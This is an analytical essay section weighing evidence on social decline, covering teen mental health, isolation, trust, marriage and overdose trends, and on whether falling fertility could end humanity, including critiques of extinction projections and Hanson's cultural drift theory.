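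The SAMHSA survey suggests that these "deaths of despair" are a poor gauge of a society's morale. Between 2021 and 2025 the share of people with a drug use disorder did not change, nor did the share who used illicitly made fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most overdose deaths. Yet overdose deaths fell by more than a third from their peak. The survey leaves out people in prisons and other institutions, so it misses some of those at greatest risk, but drug use most likely became less deadly rather than much rarer. Researchers credit wider supplies of naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, along with more treatment and possibly Chinese controls on the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Another cause they mention is that many of the people most likely to overdose have already died.

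The rise in overdoses was real, and it killed hundreds of thousands of people. But it does not show a trend towards social breakdown because, like the murder wave of 2020, it reversed. Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, also draws a parallel with homicide.

Suicide trends outside the United States are mixed. South Korea's suicide rate rose to about 29 per 100,000 in 2024, roughly twice the American rate. But the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates causes of death, found that the world's age-adjusted suicide rate fell by about 40% between 1990 and 2021. That decline is evidence against the view that humanity as a whole is sinking into despair.

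### The dispute over smartphones

If the rise in teenage distress was real, whether it lasts depends partly on its cause. Twenge and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blame smartphones and social media, and Twenge dates the start of the rise to around 2012, about when teenagers were acquiring both. Their best-known critic, the developmental psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewed Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* in *The great rewiring* (2024). She called the book's central claim "not supported by science" and warned that it could distract people from the real causes. She has since gone further, arguing that the data show a resilient generation rather than an anxious one, according to UC Irvine's *Candice Odgers takes on the teen mental health panic with data*.

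Haidt and Rausch now separate the question of whether social media is safe for teenagers today from the question of whether its spread caused the rise in mental illness in the 2010s. People often treat the two as one. Haidt and Rausch answer no to the first and yes to the second, but concede that the second is harder and ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, in which a claim only has to be more likely true than not.

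The simplest studies measure social media use and mental health at a single point in time. *Associations Between Social Media Use and Mental Disorders in Adolescents* (2025) pooled 68 results from 24 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The results differed so much between studies that this average means little. An earlier, much-quoted estimate, cited in Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*, is that technology use explains only 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. Neither figure shows which way the causation runs, since unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online.

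Following the same children over time helps with that.

- In Melbourne, teenagers who used social media for more than two hours a day were more likely to have high depressive symptoms a year later than those who used it for less than one. The difference was 6.3 in every 100, according to *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (2026), and the estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13.
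- In London, 11- and 12-year-olds who spent over three hours a day on social networks had 1.47 times the odds of more severe depressive symptoms at 13 to 15, compared with those who spent half an hour or less. This comes from *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* (2026).
- In Manchester, researchers who followed about 25,000 pupils found no sign that heavier use led to more symptoms a year later.

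Experiments give stronger evidence still, because the researcher decides who cuts back on social media. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants. Cutting back reduced depressive symptoms by a quarter of a standard deviation, which would leave the average person who cut back with fewer symptoms than about 60% of those who did not. The effect is modest but not negligible for a treatment that costs so little.

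Monika Neff Lind, Stephen Schueller and Odgers reviewed the randomised experiments and found that none had tested the age group that governments are now banning from social media, according to ScienceBlog's *Governments Are Banning Teens from Social Media Without Any Evidence*. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence*, the psychologist José César Perales cautions that their article is not a systematic review and that Odgers is among the most sceptical researchers in the field.

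A rough comparison suggests that effects of this size contributed to the trend but don't fully explain it. If the Melbourne difference is entirely causal, and half of all teenagers went from under an hour a day to over two, the share with high depressive symptoms would rise by about three percentage points. Persistent sadness among American students, which is a different measure, rose by ten points in the decade to 2023.

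Haidt's side reasonably replies that studies of individuals miss effects on the group. A girl who deletes Instagram still has friends who are all on it. Haidt and Rausch cite a study in which American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. But the students were willing to pay to have most people on their campus, themselves included, quit together. If the harm comes from everyone being online at once, a trial that removes one person at a time will understate it.

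However, American teenagers still average nearly five hours a day on social media, and their depression rate has fallen by a quarter since 2021. Perhaps the pandemic had raised the rate above the level social media alone would have caused. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) point out in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* that professional bodies have looked at the same research and disagree. Social media probably harms some teenagers, but its share of the historical rise in depression is unknown. If that share is large, it is mildly good news for anyone worried about permanent decline, because people can change how they use a product.

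### Isolation and trust

The most famous evidence that Americans have become isolated is a 2006 paper by the sociologists Miller McPherson, Lynn Smith-Lovin and Matthew Brashears, *Social Isolation in America*. They used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. In 1985 and 2004 its interviewers asked people to name those with whom they had discussed important matters in the past six months. The average number of names fell from 2.94 to 2.08, and the share of people who named nobody rose from 10% to almost 25%. (A later correction of a coding error lowered the second figure slightly.)

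The 2004 General Social Survey suggested that the share of Americans with no one to confide in had more than doubled in 19 years. Claude Fischer, a sociologist at Berkeley, thought this was too strange to be true. In *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* (2009), he showed that it clashed with other evidence about people's social lives, and that the 2004 answers contained oddities, such as sociable people who reported having no confidants. He suspected a fault in how the survey was conducted that year, perhaps because the question came after others that had tired people out. Naming a confidant leads to further questions about that person, so a tired respondent has a reason to name none. Fischer concluded that nobody should use the 2004 data to infer whether networks had shrunk, and that they probably had not.

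McPherson and colleagues defended their result, but in 2013 Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin found that the number of confidants people named depended heavily on the interviewer. Some interviewers recorded implausibly many people with no confidants. After accounting for this, Paik and Sanchagrin no longer found good evidence of a large rise in isolation. The original finding still circulates, but it should no longer be used.

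Time diaries give better evidence that people are spending more time alone. In the American Time Use Survey, people list their activities for one day and say who was with them. Viji Kannan and Peter Veazie calculated in 2023 that the average time spent alone rose from 285 minutes a day in 2003 to 309 in 2019 and 333 in 2020. Time with friends in person fell from about an hour a day to little more than half an hour before the pandemic began. An ageing population explains some of this, since older people are more likely to live alone. The diaries also count people as alone when they are talking to friends online, so part of the change is a shift from seeing friends in person to talking to them online. Even so, these two factors are unlikely to explain all of the drop in time with friends, which was nearly half.

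The evidence on loneliness is much weaker than the evidence on time spent alone. Loneliness seems to have risen among young people, but a rise among everyone else is unproven. Gallup found that 25% of American adults in early 2021 had felt lonely for much of the previous day, compared with 20% in late 2024, but that series is too short to show a long-term trend. A 2019 study led by the psychologist Louise Hawkley found that older Americans were no lonelier than earlier generations had been at the same age. Among teenagers, loneliness at school rose between 2012 and 2018 in 34 of the 35 countries with PISA data, according to Haidt and Rausch.

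Trust in other people has fallen in the United States, as Scott Alexander's objection to Mastroianni and Gilbert suggested. The General Social Survey found that 46% of Americans thought most people could be trusted in 1972, and 34% in 2018. The question's wording hardly changed, and the fall is too large and gradual to be the result of one bad survey. It may have stopped, since the Pew Research Center also found 34% in 2023–24. Trust doesn't always fall as societies modernize. In Denmark, the share who trust most people rose from about half in 1979 to more than three-quarters some 30 years later, while Danes were becoming richer, less religious and more likely to live alone.

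### Marriage and divorce

People who say the family is breaking down may mean that fewer people marry or that more marriages fail. In the United States, fewer people do marry, but the share of marriages that fail has not risen for about 40 years.

The American marriage rate fell from 8.2 per 1,000 people in 2000 to 6.1 in 2023. The divorce rate fell from a peak of 5.3 in 1981 to 2.4 in 2023, though a few states, including California, do not report divorces. That fall overstates the improvement, because people who never marry cannot divorce. The better measure is divorces per 1,000 married women, which fell from about 23 in 1980 to between 14 and 15 in recent years, a drop of more than a third, compared with more than half for the cruder rate.

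Marriages have become more stable, but this may not be true of relationships in general. Americans now marry later, and those who marry are more likely to have degrees and steady incomes, which are associated with lasting marriages. Many couples who would once have married young and divorced now live together and split up instead, and no register records those separations.

Children's living arrangements are a useful check because they don't depend on whether the parents married. In 1960, 88% of American children lived with two parents. By the mid-1990s it was under 70%, and in 2023 it was about 71%. The later figures include unmarried parents who live together, whom the Census Bureau often could not identify before 2007. Without them, the total would be a few points lower. The fall ended about 30 years ago, so it isn't evidence of a continuing decline.

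The share of young adults who live with a partner has kept falling. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, 59% lived with a spouse in 1978 and 30% in 2018. More couples lived together without marrying, but this made up only part of the difference. According to Pew, the share of 25- to 54-year-olds with neither a spouse nor a live-in partner rose from 29% in 1990 to 38% in 2019. Among all adults, that share fell slightly, from 44% in 2019 to 42% in 2023.

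The marriage rate in the European Union fell from about 8 per 1,000 people in 1964 to about 4 in 2023. The divorce rate roughly doubled over the same period from a very low base, partly because Italy, Spain and Ireland did not allow divorce in 1964. Failed marriages in those countries could not appear in divorce statistics until the law changed. European divorce rates have fallen gradually since the mid-2000s.

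The decline in marriage matters more in East Asia, where few couples live together without marrying. In Japan, 28% of men and 18% of women had never married by the age of 50 in 2020, up from 3% and 4% in 1980. In a 2021 government survey, 72% of unmarried Japanese men and 64% of unmarried women aged 18 to 34 said they had no partner. In South Korea, marriages fell from about 327,000 in 2012 to 194,000 in 2023. They then rose by 15% in 2024, the biggest rise since records began in 1970, while divorces fell. It is too early to know whether the rise was more than couples holding weddings delayed by the pandemic.

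A new rule can change divorce figures quickly. In January 2021, China introduced a 30-day waiting period for couples divorcing by mutual consent. Divorces at registry offices fell by about 43% that year, but a drop that large is unlikely to mean that Chinese marriages had become that much happier.

### Harm to people and danger to institutions

Four trends hold up after these checks: American teenagers are more distressed than they were around 2010, Americans spend more time alone, they trust each other less than they did in the 1970s, and young adults in many rich countries are less likely to live with a partner. But these trends don't move together, as they should if they had a single cause. The teenage suicide rate fell between 2000 and 2007, according to figures that Corredor-Waldron and Currie cite, although young adults had been pairing up less for decades by then. The divorce rate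 also fell throughout the years when teenage depression rose.

These problems are also a long way from causing a state to fail. The overdose epidemic is the clearest example because it was so severe. At its peak it killed about 300 Americans a day, yet the government kept collecting taxes and hospitals stayed open. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the country's age-adjusted death rate in 2025 was the lowest ever recorded. A society can keep functioning while it fails a great many of its members, and the reason to help them would be just as strong if there were no risk of collapse.

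To endanger institutions, a trend has to deprive them of something they need, such as workers, revenue or people's willingness to obey the law. Depression does some of this when it keeps people out of work, but the recent American changes have been improvements, which doesn't fit a worsening spiral. Distrust is a stronger candidate, since governments rely on people complying without force. However, the share of Americans who trust the federal government to do what is right most of the time fell from 77% in 1964 to around 20% in recent years, and most of that fall had happened by 1980. The effects of low trust on a state can evidently take more than 40 years to develop fully.

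The decline in partnership affects how many workers and taxpayers there will be, because a generation that does not pair up may have very few children. Loneliness is different, since a lonely generation can have happier children.

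## Whether falling birth rates could end humanity

Low fertility could cause extinction without any state failing first, but only if it affected every community on Earth and lasted for a very long time. Most of the disagreement is about whether it would spread that widely and last that long.

### How demographers measure fertility

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through one year's birth rates at every age. No real woman does, because the rate combines women born in different years. The French rate for 1970, for example, includes births to 35-year-olds born in 1935 and to 36-year-olds born in 1934, as Geruso and Spears (2025) explain in *Childless or Child-fewer?* Completed family size is the average number of children that women born in a given year actually have over their lives. It determines whether one generation replaces another, but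 nobody will know the figure for women born in 2000 until about 2045 or 2050, as Geruso and Spears point out in *With a Whimper*.

The total fertility rate falls when women postpone births, even if they have just as many in the end. Demographers call this a tempo effect. Suppose every woman has two children, but the average age at childbirth rises by a tenth of a year every year. Ten calendar years then contain only nine years' worth of births, and the total fertility rate is 1.8 instead of 2. When the postponement stops, the rate returns to 2.

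Parents can also bring births forward, perhaps to collect a new benefit, which temporarily raises the annual rate. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, warn that policies to encourage births can greatly change the annual figures with little effect on how many children women have in total. In *Cohort Fertility Measures Derived from Wpp 2024*, which covers all countries, UN demographers Gonnella, Kantorova and colleagues (2025) found that swings in the annual rate often had little effect on completed family size and never changed it suddenly.

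Later childbearing does not fully explain low fertility, because completed family size has also fallen and is now about 1.8 children per woman in Canada, 1.5 in Taiwan and 1.4 in Japan.

Replacement fertility is slightly above two children per woman. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 100 women need about 205 births to have 100 daughters. They need a few more because some daughters die before they can have children, and how many more varies by place. In the 2010s, the replacement rate was 2.39 in the poor Indian state of Uttar Pradesh and 2.09 in Kerala, where fewer people die young.

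The decline in partnership leaves more people childless, but greater childlessness explains less than half of the recent fall in family size in rich and middle-income countries. Geruso and Spears compared the latest women there to reach the end of their childbearing years with those born 20 years earlier. Completed family size had fallen by 0.25 children on average. Greater childlessness accounted for 38% of that, and mothers having fewer children accounted for the rest. In 12 of 31 countries, even mothers averaged fewer than 2.1 children. Pairing up late may be part of the reason mothers are having fewer children, because it leaves less time for a second or third child.

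### World fertility in 2026

In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick published *Terra Incognita*, a paper on the economics of a shrinking world. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they calculate that world fertility is now at most 2.19 children per woman, compared with a replacement rate of about 2.20. They consider the UN's 2026 figure of 2.23 too high because it does not fully reflect recent falls in births in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines.

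A gap of 0.01 is within the margin of error. Countries register only about 77% of births, according to an estimate cited in *Human Extinction* (Swanson and Tayman, 2025), so demographers have to estimate the rest from surveys and censuses. The date of the crossing is also uncertain. Fernández-Villaverde suggested 2023 in an interview with Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, while [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism* gives a projected date of 2036.

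The direction of fertility is much clearer. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model that splits each country's fertility since 1950 into a component shared worldwide and a trend of its own. The shared component peaked in 1978. The separate trends are now the main source of the decline in fertility, and they are negative in 219 of 236 countries and territories, with none levelling off, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026).

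Very low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. Thailand's total fertility rate was 0.87 in 2025, Colombia's was 1.01, Iran's was 1.35 and Mexico's was 1.51, according to Qazinform. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that none of the usual explanations, including housing costs, smartphones and changing social norms, fits the whole pattern. They conjecture instead that modern life itself makes it hard to have a third child and easy to have none.

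A population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement, because the large generations of the past are still having children. Demographers call this momentum. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, counts 121 countries and territories at or below replacement, and expects 58 of them to have more people in 2050 than now, according to BAQ.KZ's *Әлем қартайып бара ма?*

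Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world's population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056 if current trends continue. This is close to the UN's low-fertility scenario, which peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053, but below its main projection, which peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084. The UN has also lowered its projection for 2100, from 11.21 billion people in its 2015 edition to 10.18 billion in its 2024 edition. The next edition was due in 2026, but [Re]Group reports that budget cuts delayed it, and Engelman (2026), in *Demographic and Contraceptive Research Technology and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics*, expects it in mid-2027.

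### How long extinction would take

The basic arithmetic needs only the fertility rate (F), the replacement rate (R) and the length of a generation, here 30 years. Ignoring momentum, the population after t years is:

population after t years = starting population × (F ÷ R)^(t ÷ 30)

With 1.5 children per woman and a replacement rate of 2.1, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before. The table starts from 8.2 billion people and shows how much the result depends on the fertility rate. It uses 10,000 people as a convenient marker, not a known limit for survival.

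| Children per woman | Population halves every | Falls to 1 billion after | Falls to 10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 135 years | 410 years | 2,650 years |
| 1.5 | 62 years | 190 years | 1,200 years |
| 1.2 | 37 years | 110 years | 730 years |
| 1.0 | 28 years | 85 years | 550 years |

More detailed projections show a similar rate of decline but a later start. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) follows the UN's projection for each country until 2100, then gradually moves every country's fertility towards a single long-run rate. If that rate is 1.2, roughly East Asia's at the time, the world's population falls to 1 billion by 2340 and to 500 million by 2380. It halves in those 40 years, close to the 37 in the table.

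Longer lives would barely slow the decline. Spears and colleagues assumed life expectancy would rise to 100 everywhere, and raising it to 120 made little difference. Most of the extra years come after people have finished having children, so they add few births.

About 120 billion people have been born so far. If world fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020, only about 26 billion more people will ever be born. More than four-fifths of all human births would then be in the past. Geruso and Spears use this to argue that people who care about the distant future should worry about low birth rates as well as sudden disasters. They admit that there is "something silly" about following the projection down to the last couple. The models assume that people in a world of a few thousand would choose family sizes much as people do in a world of billions.

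Extinction from low birth rates would also be slow enough that another danger could kill everyone first, or people could start having more children. If some other danger has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each century, it has about an 11% chance of doing so during the 1,200 years that a fertility rate of 1.5 takes to reduce the population to 10,000. Over the same period, people would have about 40 generations in which to raise the birth rate.

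### The prediction of extinction by 2394

Swanson and Tayman, both demographers, conclude that humans could be extinct much sooner, by 2394, if the current decline in birth rates continues. Their method is standard for short projections.

The calculation starts with the number of people in each five-year age group in 2019 and 2024. Comparing the two years gives a survival rate for each group. For instance, the number of children aged 5 to 9 in 2024 was 99.1% of the number aged 0 to 4 in 2019. Applying these rates repeatedly moves everyone now alive into older age groups until they die.

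Swanson and Tayman project the number of young children using the child-adult ratio, the number of children under five divided by the number of people aged 15 to 44. This ratio fell from 0.197 in 2019 to 0.183 in 2024, a drop of 7.5%. They assume that it continues to fall by 7.5% every five years indefinitely, while death rates at each age stay the same.

| Year | Projected population |
|---|---|
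| 2024 | 8.06 billion |
| 2074 | 7.57 billion |
| 2124 | 2.77 billion |
| 2174 | 363 million |
| 2224 | 16.7 million |
| 2274 | 273,000 |
| 2324 | 1,694 |
| 2394 | 0 |

The early date comes from assuming that the ratio never stops falling. After a century, or 20 steps, the ratio would be 0.925^20, or 21%, of its present level. If births per woman fell in proportion, the world average would be a little under 0.5, just over half of Thailand's rate today. After two centuries it would be about 0.1, or one child for every ten women. No country has come near that, and Swanson and Tayman give no reason why the whole world would.

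If the ratio instead stopped falling after 50 years, women would have about one child each on average. The population would then fall to 10,000 around 2650 and to zero around the year 3000, by the generational arithmetic above. If the ratio stayed at its 2024 level, humanity would die out very slowly or not at all, because world fertility is still so close to replacement.

The trend is also based on two dates only five years apart. Pielke (2025) reports in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think* that Fernández-Villaverde believes the worldwide decline in fertility sped up around 2014. If so, Swanson and Tayman measured the decline when it was unusually fast. Even a small change in the data shifts the projected date of extinction, which moved to 2430 when they repeated the calculation with UN figures instead of US Census Bureau figures.

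Swanson and Tayman acknowledge that their projection does not account for uncertainty, and they recommend testing other paths for births and deaths. They also argue that the UN's main projection would eventually reach zero if extended, because it puts fertility at about 1.84 births per woman in 2100. That is true, but at that rate the population would take about 3,100 years to fall from 10.2 billion to 10,000.

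A useful projection for comparing low fertility with AI assumes that all births stopped in 2024. Even then, the last people would die around 2134, though society would break down well before that because everyone alive by 2089 would be at least 65. Low fertility alone therefore cannot kill everyone this century. Anyone who calls it a more likely cause of extinction than AI must be considering a much longer period.

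### Failed forecasts of overpopulation

People have also made the opposite mistake, projecting that population growth would keep speeding up. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday* in the journal *Science*. They fitted a curve to estimates of the world's population over about 2,000 years, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their tone was playful, but the curve matched the past well because population growth had been speeding up for centuries. Growth began to slow later in the 1960s, and the Population Reference Bureau puts the world's population in 2026 at 8.2 billion.

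In the opening of *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He was right that the population would keep growing quickly, and it has more than doubled since then. But far fewer people died of famine than he forecast, largely because farmers learned to grow much more food on the same land. Someone who correctly predicts that the population will shrink could likewise be wrong about the effects.

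Some population forecasts from that time were accurate. In 1968 the UN projected the world's population in 2000 to within 4.6%. Its 1990 projection for 2025 was off by about 3.6%, according to Geruso and Spears. These projections were close because most of the people who would become parents in the next 30 years were already alive, so demographers could count them. A forecast for 2394 depends on the choices of people whose great-great-grandparents are not yet born. The record therefore gives good reason to trust projections for the next few decades but very little reason to trust forecasts for the next few centuries, including the forecast that small groups with large families will come to make up most of the world's population.

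### Whether low fertility will last

So far, countries that have fallen well below replacement have stayed there. In 27 countries with reliable records, completed family size has fallen below 1.9 at some point for women born since 1950, and it has not since risen above 2 in any of them. Annual rates have been a little more variable. *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950-2021, with forecasts to 2100*, published in 2024, found 47 places where the total fertility rate rose at least once after reaching a low point below replacement, but only three where it returned above replacement.

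There is also no obvious reason for fertility to settle at two children per woman, since the average results from many couples' separate decisions. Demographers have proposed a "low-fertility trap", in which small families become normal and people arrange their homes, careers and expectations around them. People who grow up among few children may then want few themselves.

Governments have had little success in changing birth rates. Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland each spend about twice as large a share of national income on family benefits as the United States, but in 2019 none had a total fertility rate higher than the American rate of 1.70. Sweden and Denmark matched it, while Norway's rate was 1.53 and Finland's was 1.35. Coercive policies have a worse record. China's rate had already fallen to about 2.5 when the government adopted its one-child policy in 1980, and Geruso and Spears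 argue that policies of this kind did terrible harm without changing fertility much.

The demographers Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková estimate a 90% chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2250, and the same chance for 2300. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are less willing to give a number. In concluding remarks reposted in Sawyer's *New Paper* (2026), they expect a small recovery as postponed births occur, followed by fertility rates near 1 in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe. They add that AI or changes in the population's make-up could alter all of this.

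The evidence that low fertility persists covers a short time compared with how long extinction would take. Women born since 1950 span little more than one generation of completed families, and the 27 countries share many technologies and ideas, so they are not 27 independent tests. At 1.5 children per woman, the population would take about 40 generations to fall to 10,000. If each generation had a 1% chance of a lasting recovery, the probability that low fertility would persist through all 40 would be about 67%. With a 5% chance, it would be about 13%. One or two generations of data are too few to distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance.

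A recovery in fertility would prevent extinction even if it came late, but it would not bring back the lost population. Spears and colleagues calculated that if fertility started to return to replacement in 2125, the population would eventually settle at around 8 billion. If the return started in 2175 and fertility had been very low until then, the population could settle at only 2 to 4 billion. In their central scenario, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7% smaller.

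Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois agree that fertility is unlikely to recover as countries develop, but they argue that persistently low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable, according to IIASA, the research institute near Vienna where they work. Their argument is about the well-being of societies and doesn't change the long-run arithmetic of population decline, but it does mean that someone can expect fertility to stay low without expecting a catastrophe in any period people usually plan for.

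### Communities with large families

A world average can hide groups that are growing quickly. Take a group of 400,000 people that doubles every 20 years, which is roughly the size and growth rate of the Amish, a Christian community in North America known for limiting its use of modern technology. Suppose everyone else has 1.5 children per woman, so that the majority halves every 62 years. The two populations are equal when:

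400,000 × 2^(t ÷ 20) = 8.2 billion × 2^(−t ÷ 62)

This gives t = 217 years, when each has about 730 million people. The total population reaches its lowest point a little earlier, at about 1.3 billion, and then rises. On these assumptions low fertility never comes close to causing extinction.

But for a group to double every 20 years when generations last 30 years, each woman must have about six children, and all of those children must stay in the group. The result changes a great deal if the group's fertility also falls.

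| The group's fertility | When it equals the majority | Size of each population then |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at about 6 | 217 years | 730 million |
| Drops at once to about 3.5, so that the group doubles every 40 years | 350 years | 170 million |
| Falls from 6 by half a child per generation, and stops at 2.5 | 350 years | 160 million |
| Falls from 6 by half a child per generation, and stops at 1.5 | Never | The group peaks at about 80 million |

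In the last case, the group starts to shrink while it is still much smaller than the majority, and both then decline together. The group can still prevent extinction after its fertility falls by more than half, but only if its fertility stays above replacement.

Members leaving a group has the same effect on its growth as lower fertility. A group with six children per woman grows if it keeps more than 35% of them. With three children per woman it has to keep more than 70%, and with 2.5, about 84%.

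High fertility could also spread without a separate community. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019), Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued that people partly inherit their tendency to have children. The UN assumes that fertility in low-fertility countries tends towards a fixed long-term level. Collins and Page instead modelled people from large families having more children themselves and so becoming a bigger share of each generation. In their model, fertility rises again and the world's population grows larger than the UN projects.

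In an invented example, two of ten women have no children, three have one, three have two and two have three. They have 15 children in total, an average of 1.5 each. But six of those children come from families with three children and six from families with two, so the average child grows up in a family with 2.2 children. The next generation therefore comes disproportionately from parents who had more children than average. If it inherits a tenth of the difference between 1.5 and 2.2, it will average 1.57 children per woman.

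How far fertility then rises depends on what children inherit from their parents. If they inherit a lasting disposition, through genes or a stable culture, fertility can rise by about 0.07 children per woman each generation and reach replacement in around 250 years. If they only weakly imitate their parents' family size, fertility soon levels off at just under 1.6. Anything that lowers fertility for everyone, such as better alternatives to having a child, could cancel either gain.

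Geruso and Spears doubt that inheritance will be enough. They cite research by the economist Tom Vogl finding that, where fertility is below three, differences between families raise the average by only about 4%, which would bring an average of 1.5 up to 1.56. They also cite a study estimating that a small group with consistently high fertility would need about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population.

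Geruso and Spears also argue that fertility is falling in high-fertility groups as it is everywhere else, an objection that Chappell shares. They compared 16 groups in India, divided by education, region and religion, and found that fertility was falling in all of them and that the gap between high and low was narrowing. They write that high fertility once meant six children and now means 2.5. They doubt that a small community could keep its members to the same way of life after growing to hundreds of millions.

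Still, evidence about large groups in India is weak evidence about small communities that run their own schools and marry among themselves. Geruso and Spears accept that a lasting high-fertility culture is possible, and mainly argue that nobody should count on one. That is a sensible reason to take depopulation seriously but a poor reason to predict extinction, which requires every such community to fail, including any that form in the next thousand years. Chappell fairly describes low fertility as the simplest extinction risk, but his suggestion that it may also be the most probable depends on all of these communities failing.

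### Whether small populations are easier to destroy

Falling birth rates could endanger humanity long before the population reached zero. Geruso and Spears argue that a small population would be easier for something else to destroy, partly because some defences cost the same however many people they protect.

Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone unless people pay to deflect it. The rockets cost the same whether the world has 10 million people or 10 billion. If people are equally rich in both worlds, a 0.1% tax in the larger one raises twice as much as a 50% tax in the smaller one. The smaller world would probably also be poorer per person, since it would have fewer specialists and fewer people producing new ideas.

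A smaller population would be more vulnerable to extinction from threats that arrive regardless of how many people there are, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions. But those threats are rare, and at 1.5 children per woman, the world's population would take about 600 years to fall to 10 million. If a dangerous enough asteroid or eruption came once in a million years on average, a population that stayed that small for 10,000 years would have about a 1% chance of facing one, and it might still survive.

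Geruso and Spears deliberately leave out threats that become more or less likely as the population changes, though these may matter more. A world with fewer people would have fewer laboratories capable of making a dangerous virus and fewer crowded cities for it to spread through, but it would have fewer scientists to develop a vaccine. Nobody knows whether a smaller population would be safer from such threats or more vulnerable to them.

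## Hanson's argument that cultures have stopped correcting themselves

Some of the bad trends in mental health, partnership and trust are real, but they have no obvious common cause, and several have reversed. Robin Hanson thinks many such trends share a cause that could keep making things worse for centuries. He calls it cultural drift, meaning change in a culture's values that selection no longer corrects. If he is right, that supports two premises of the social-decline argument, that the worsening will persist and that it will spread worldwide.

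### How the theory works

Hanson starts from the idea that humans owe their success more to copying each other than to individual intelligence. People pick up habits from parents, neighbours and prestigious strangers, and groups whose habits work well grow at the expense of the rest. In his blog post *Our Big Oops*, he compares this process to driving. A car stays on the road only if its speed, the bends and the driver's reaction time all stay within limits. In an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he names four conditions that keep cultures on course and argues that all four have worsened.

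| Condition | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each | One or two hundred national cultures, whose elites share most of their norms |
| Selection | War, famine and disease soon destroyed a culture with harmful habits | Cultures are rich and mostly at peace, and rarely die |
| Change in surroundings | The world's population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles about every 20 years |
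| Change in values | Each generation tried to live as the last one had | Activists and youth movements set out to change values |

These figures are rough, and Hanson admits that any count of cultures depends on which differences matter. He ignores differences in food, clothes and favourite films, because people who differ only in those ways still marry, work and raise children in much the same way.

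Hanson accepts that technology and business practice are improving at record rates, because one firm can try something new and others can copy it. But he worries about norms that individuals cannot easily vary, such as when to marry, how much attention a child needs and what the law should forbid. One of his examples is paid organ donation, which only Iran permits, so the rest of the world has one case to learn from. He thinks norms like these improve mainly when cultures with better norms replace cultures with worse ones, and that this now hardly ever happens.

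Hanson argues by analogy that this kind of replacement matters. More of today's life descends from species in fragmented habitats, such as reefs and rainforests, than from species in large uniform ones. Industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson adds that company cultures usually decay, even though managers can dismiss almost anyone and could make fortunes by preventing it. Industries improve anyway because better firms replace worse ones. The comparison is suggestive, but a firm fails when it runs out of money, and it is less clear what counts as failure for a culture.

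Hanson counts a cultural change as drift if neither selection nor a previously evolved response to circumstances explains it. Drift can be random, but he also includes a predictable return to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less work, war, religion and fertility. He needs this second kind to explain why about half a dozen cultural trends are all lowering fertility, since random changes would have pushed it in different directions.

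Hanson considers low fertility the most plausible symptom of drift. He also suggests, with less confidence, that drift explains rising mental illness and drug addiction, excessive regulation, and overspending on education and medicine. But teenage depression and overdose deaths have fallen recently in the United States. Fertility fits his argument much better because it has fallen almost everywhere and stayed low.

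### Two meanings of "adaptive"

A culture can spread because its members have many children, or because other people's children join it. Judged by how many outsiders join, modern elite culture may be the most successful in history, since it has absorbed so many of its rivals. Hanson has to judge it by births to call it maladaptive, yet his account of cultural evolution allows people to inherit habits from anyone. His favourite precedent, early Christianity, grew in both ways. He says Christians took over the Roman Empire by doubling every 20 years for three centuries, but many of them were adult converts, while the Amish grow almost entirely by having children.

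A culture with few births can survive on recruits for a long time. Hanson's interviewer, Ivan, points out that European cities lasted for centuries even though they needed newcomers to replace the people they lost. Suppose the mainstream has 1.5 children per woman, a separate group has six, and a population needs 2.1 to maintain its size. If the group kept just enough of its children to stay the same size and the rest joined the mainstream, the group would need to be only about 15% as large as the mainstream to keep the mainstream from shrinking.

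Hanson replies that people leave strict religious groups for the mainstream while there is a large and attractive civilization to join. Once that civilization has shrunk, those who leave may form something less strict but not rebuild what was lost. He is right that people leaving groups like the Amish cannot prevent the decline soon, because these groups are far too small. But the long-run outcome then depends on how many members leave and when, as well as on how many children members have.

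### What Hanson expects to happen

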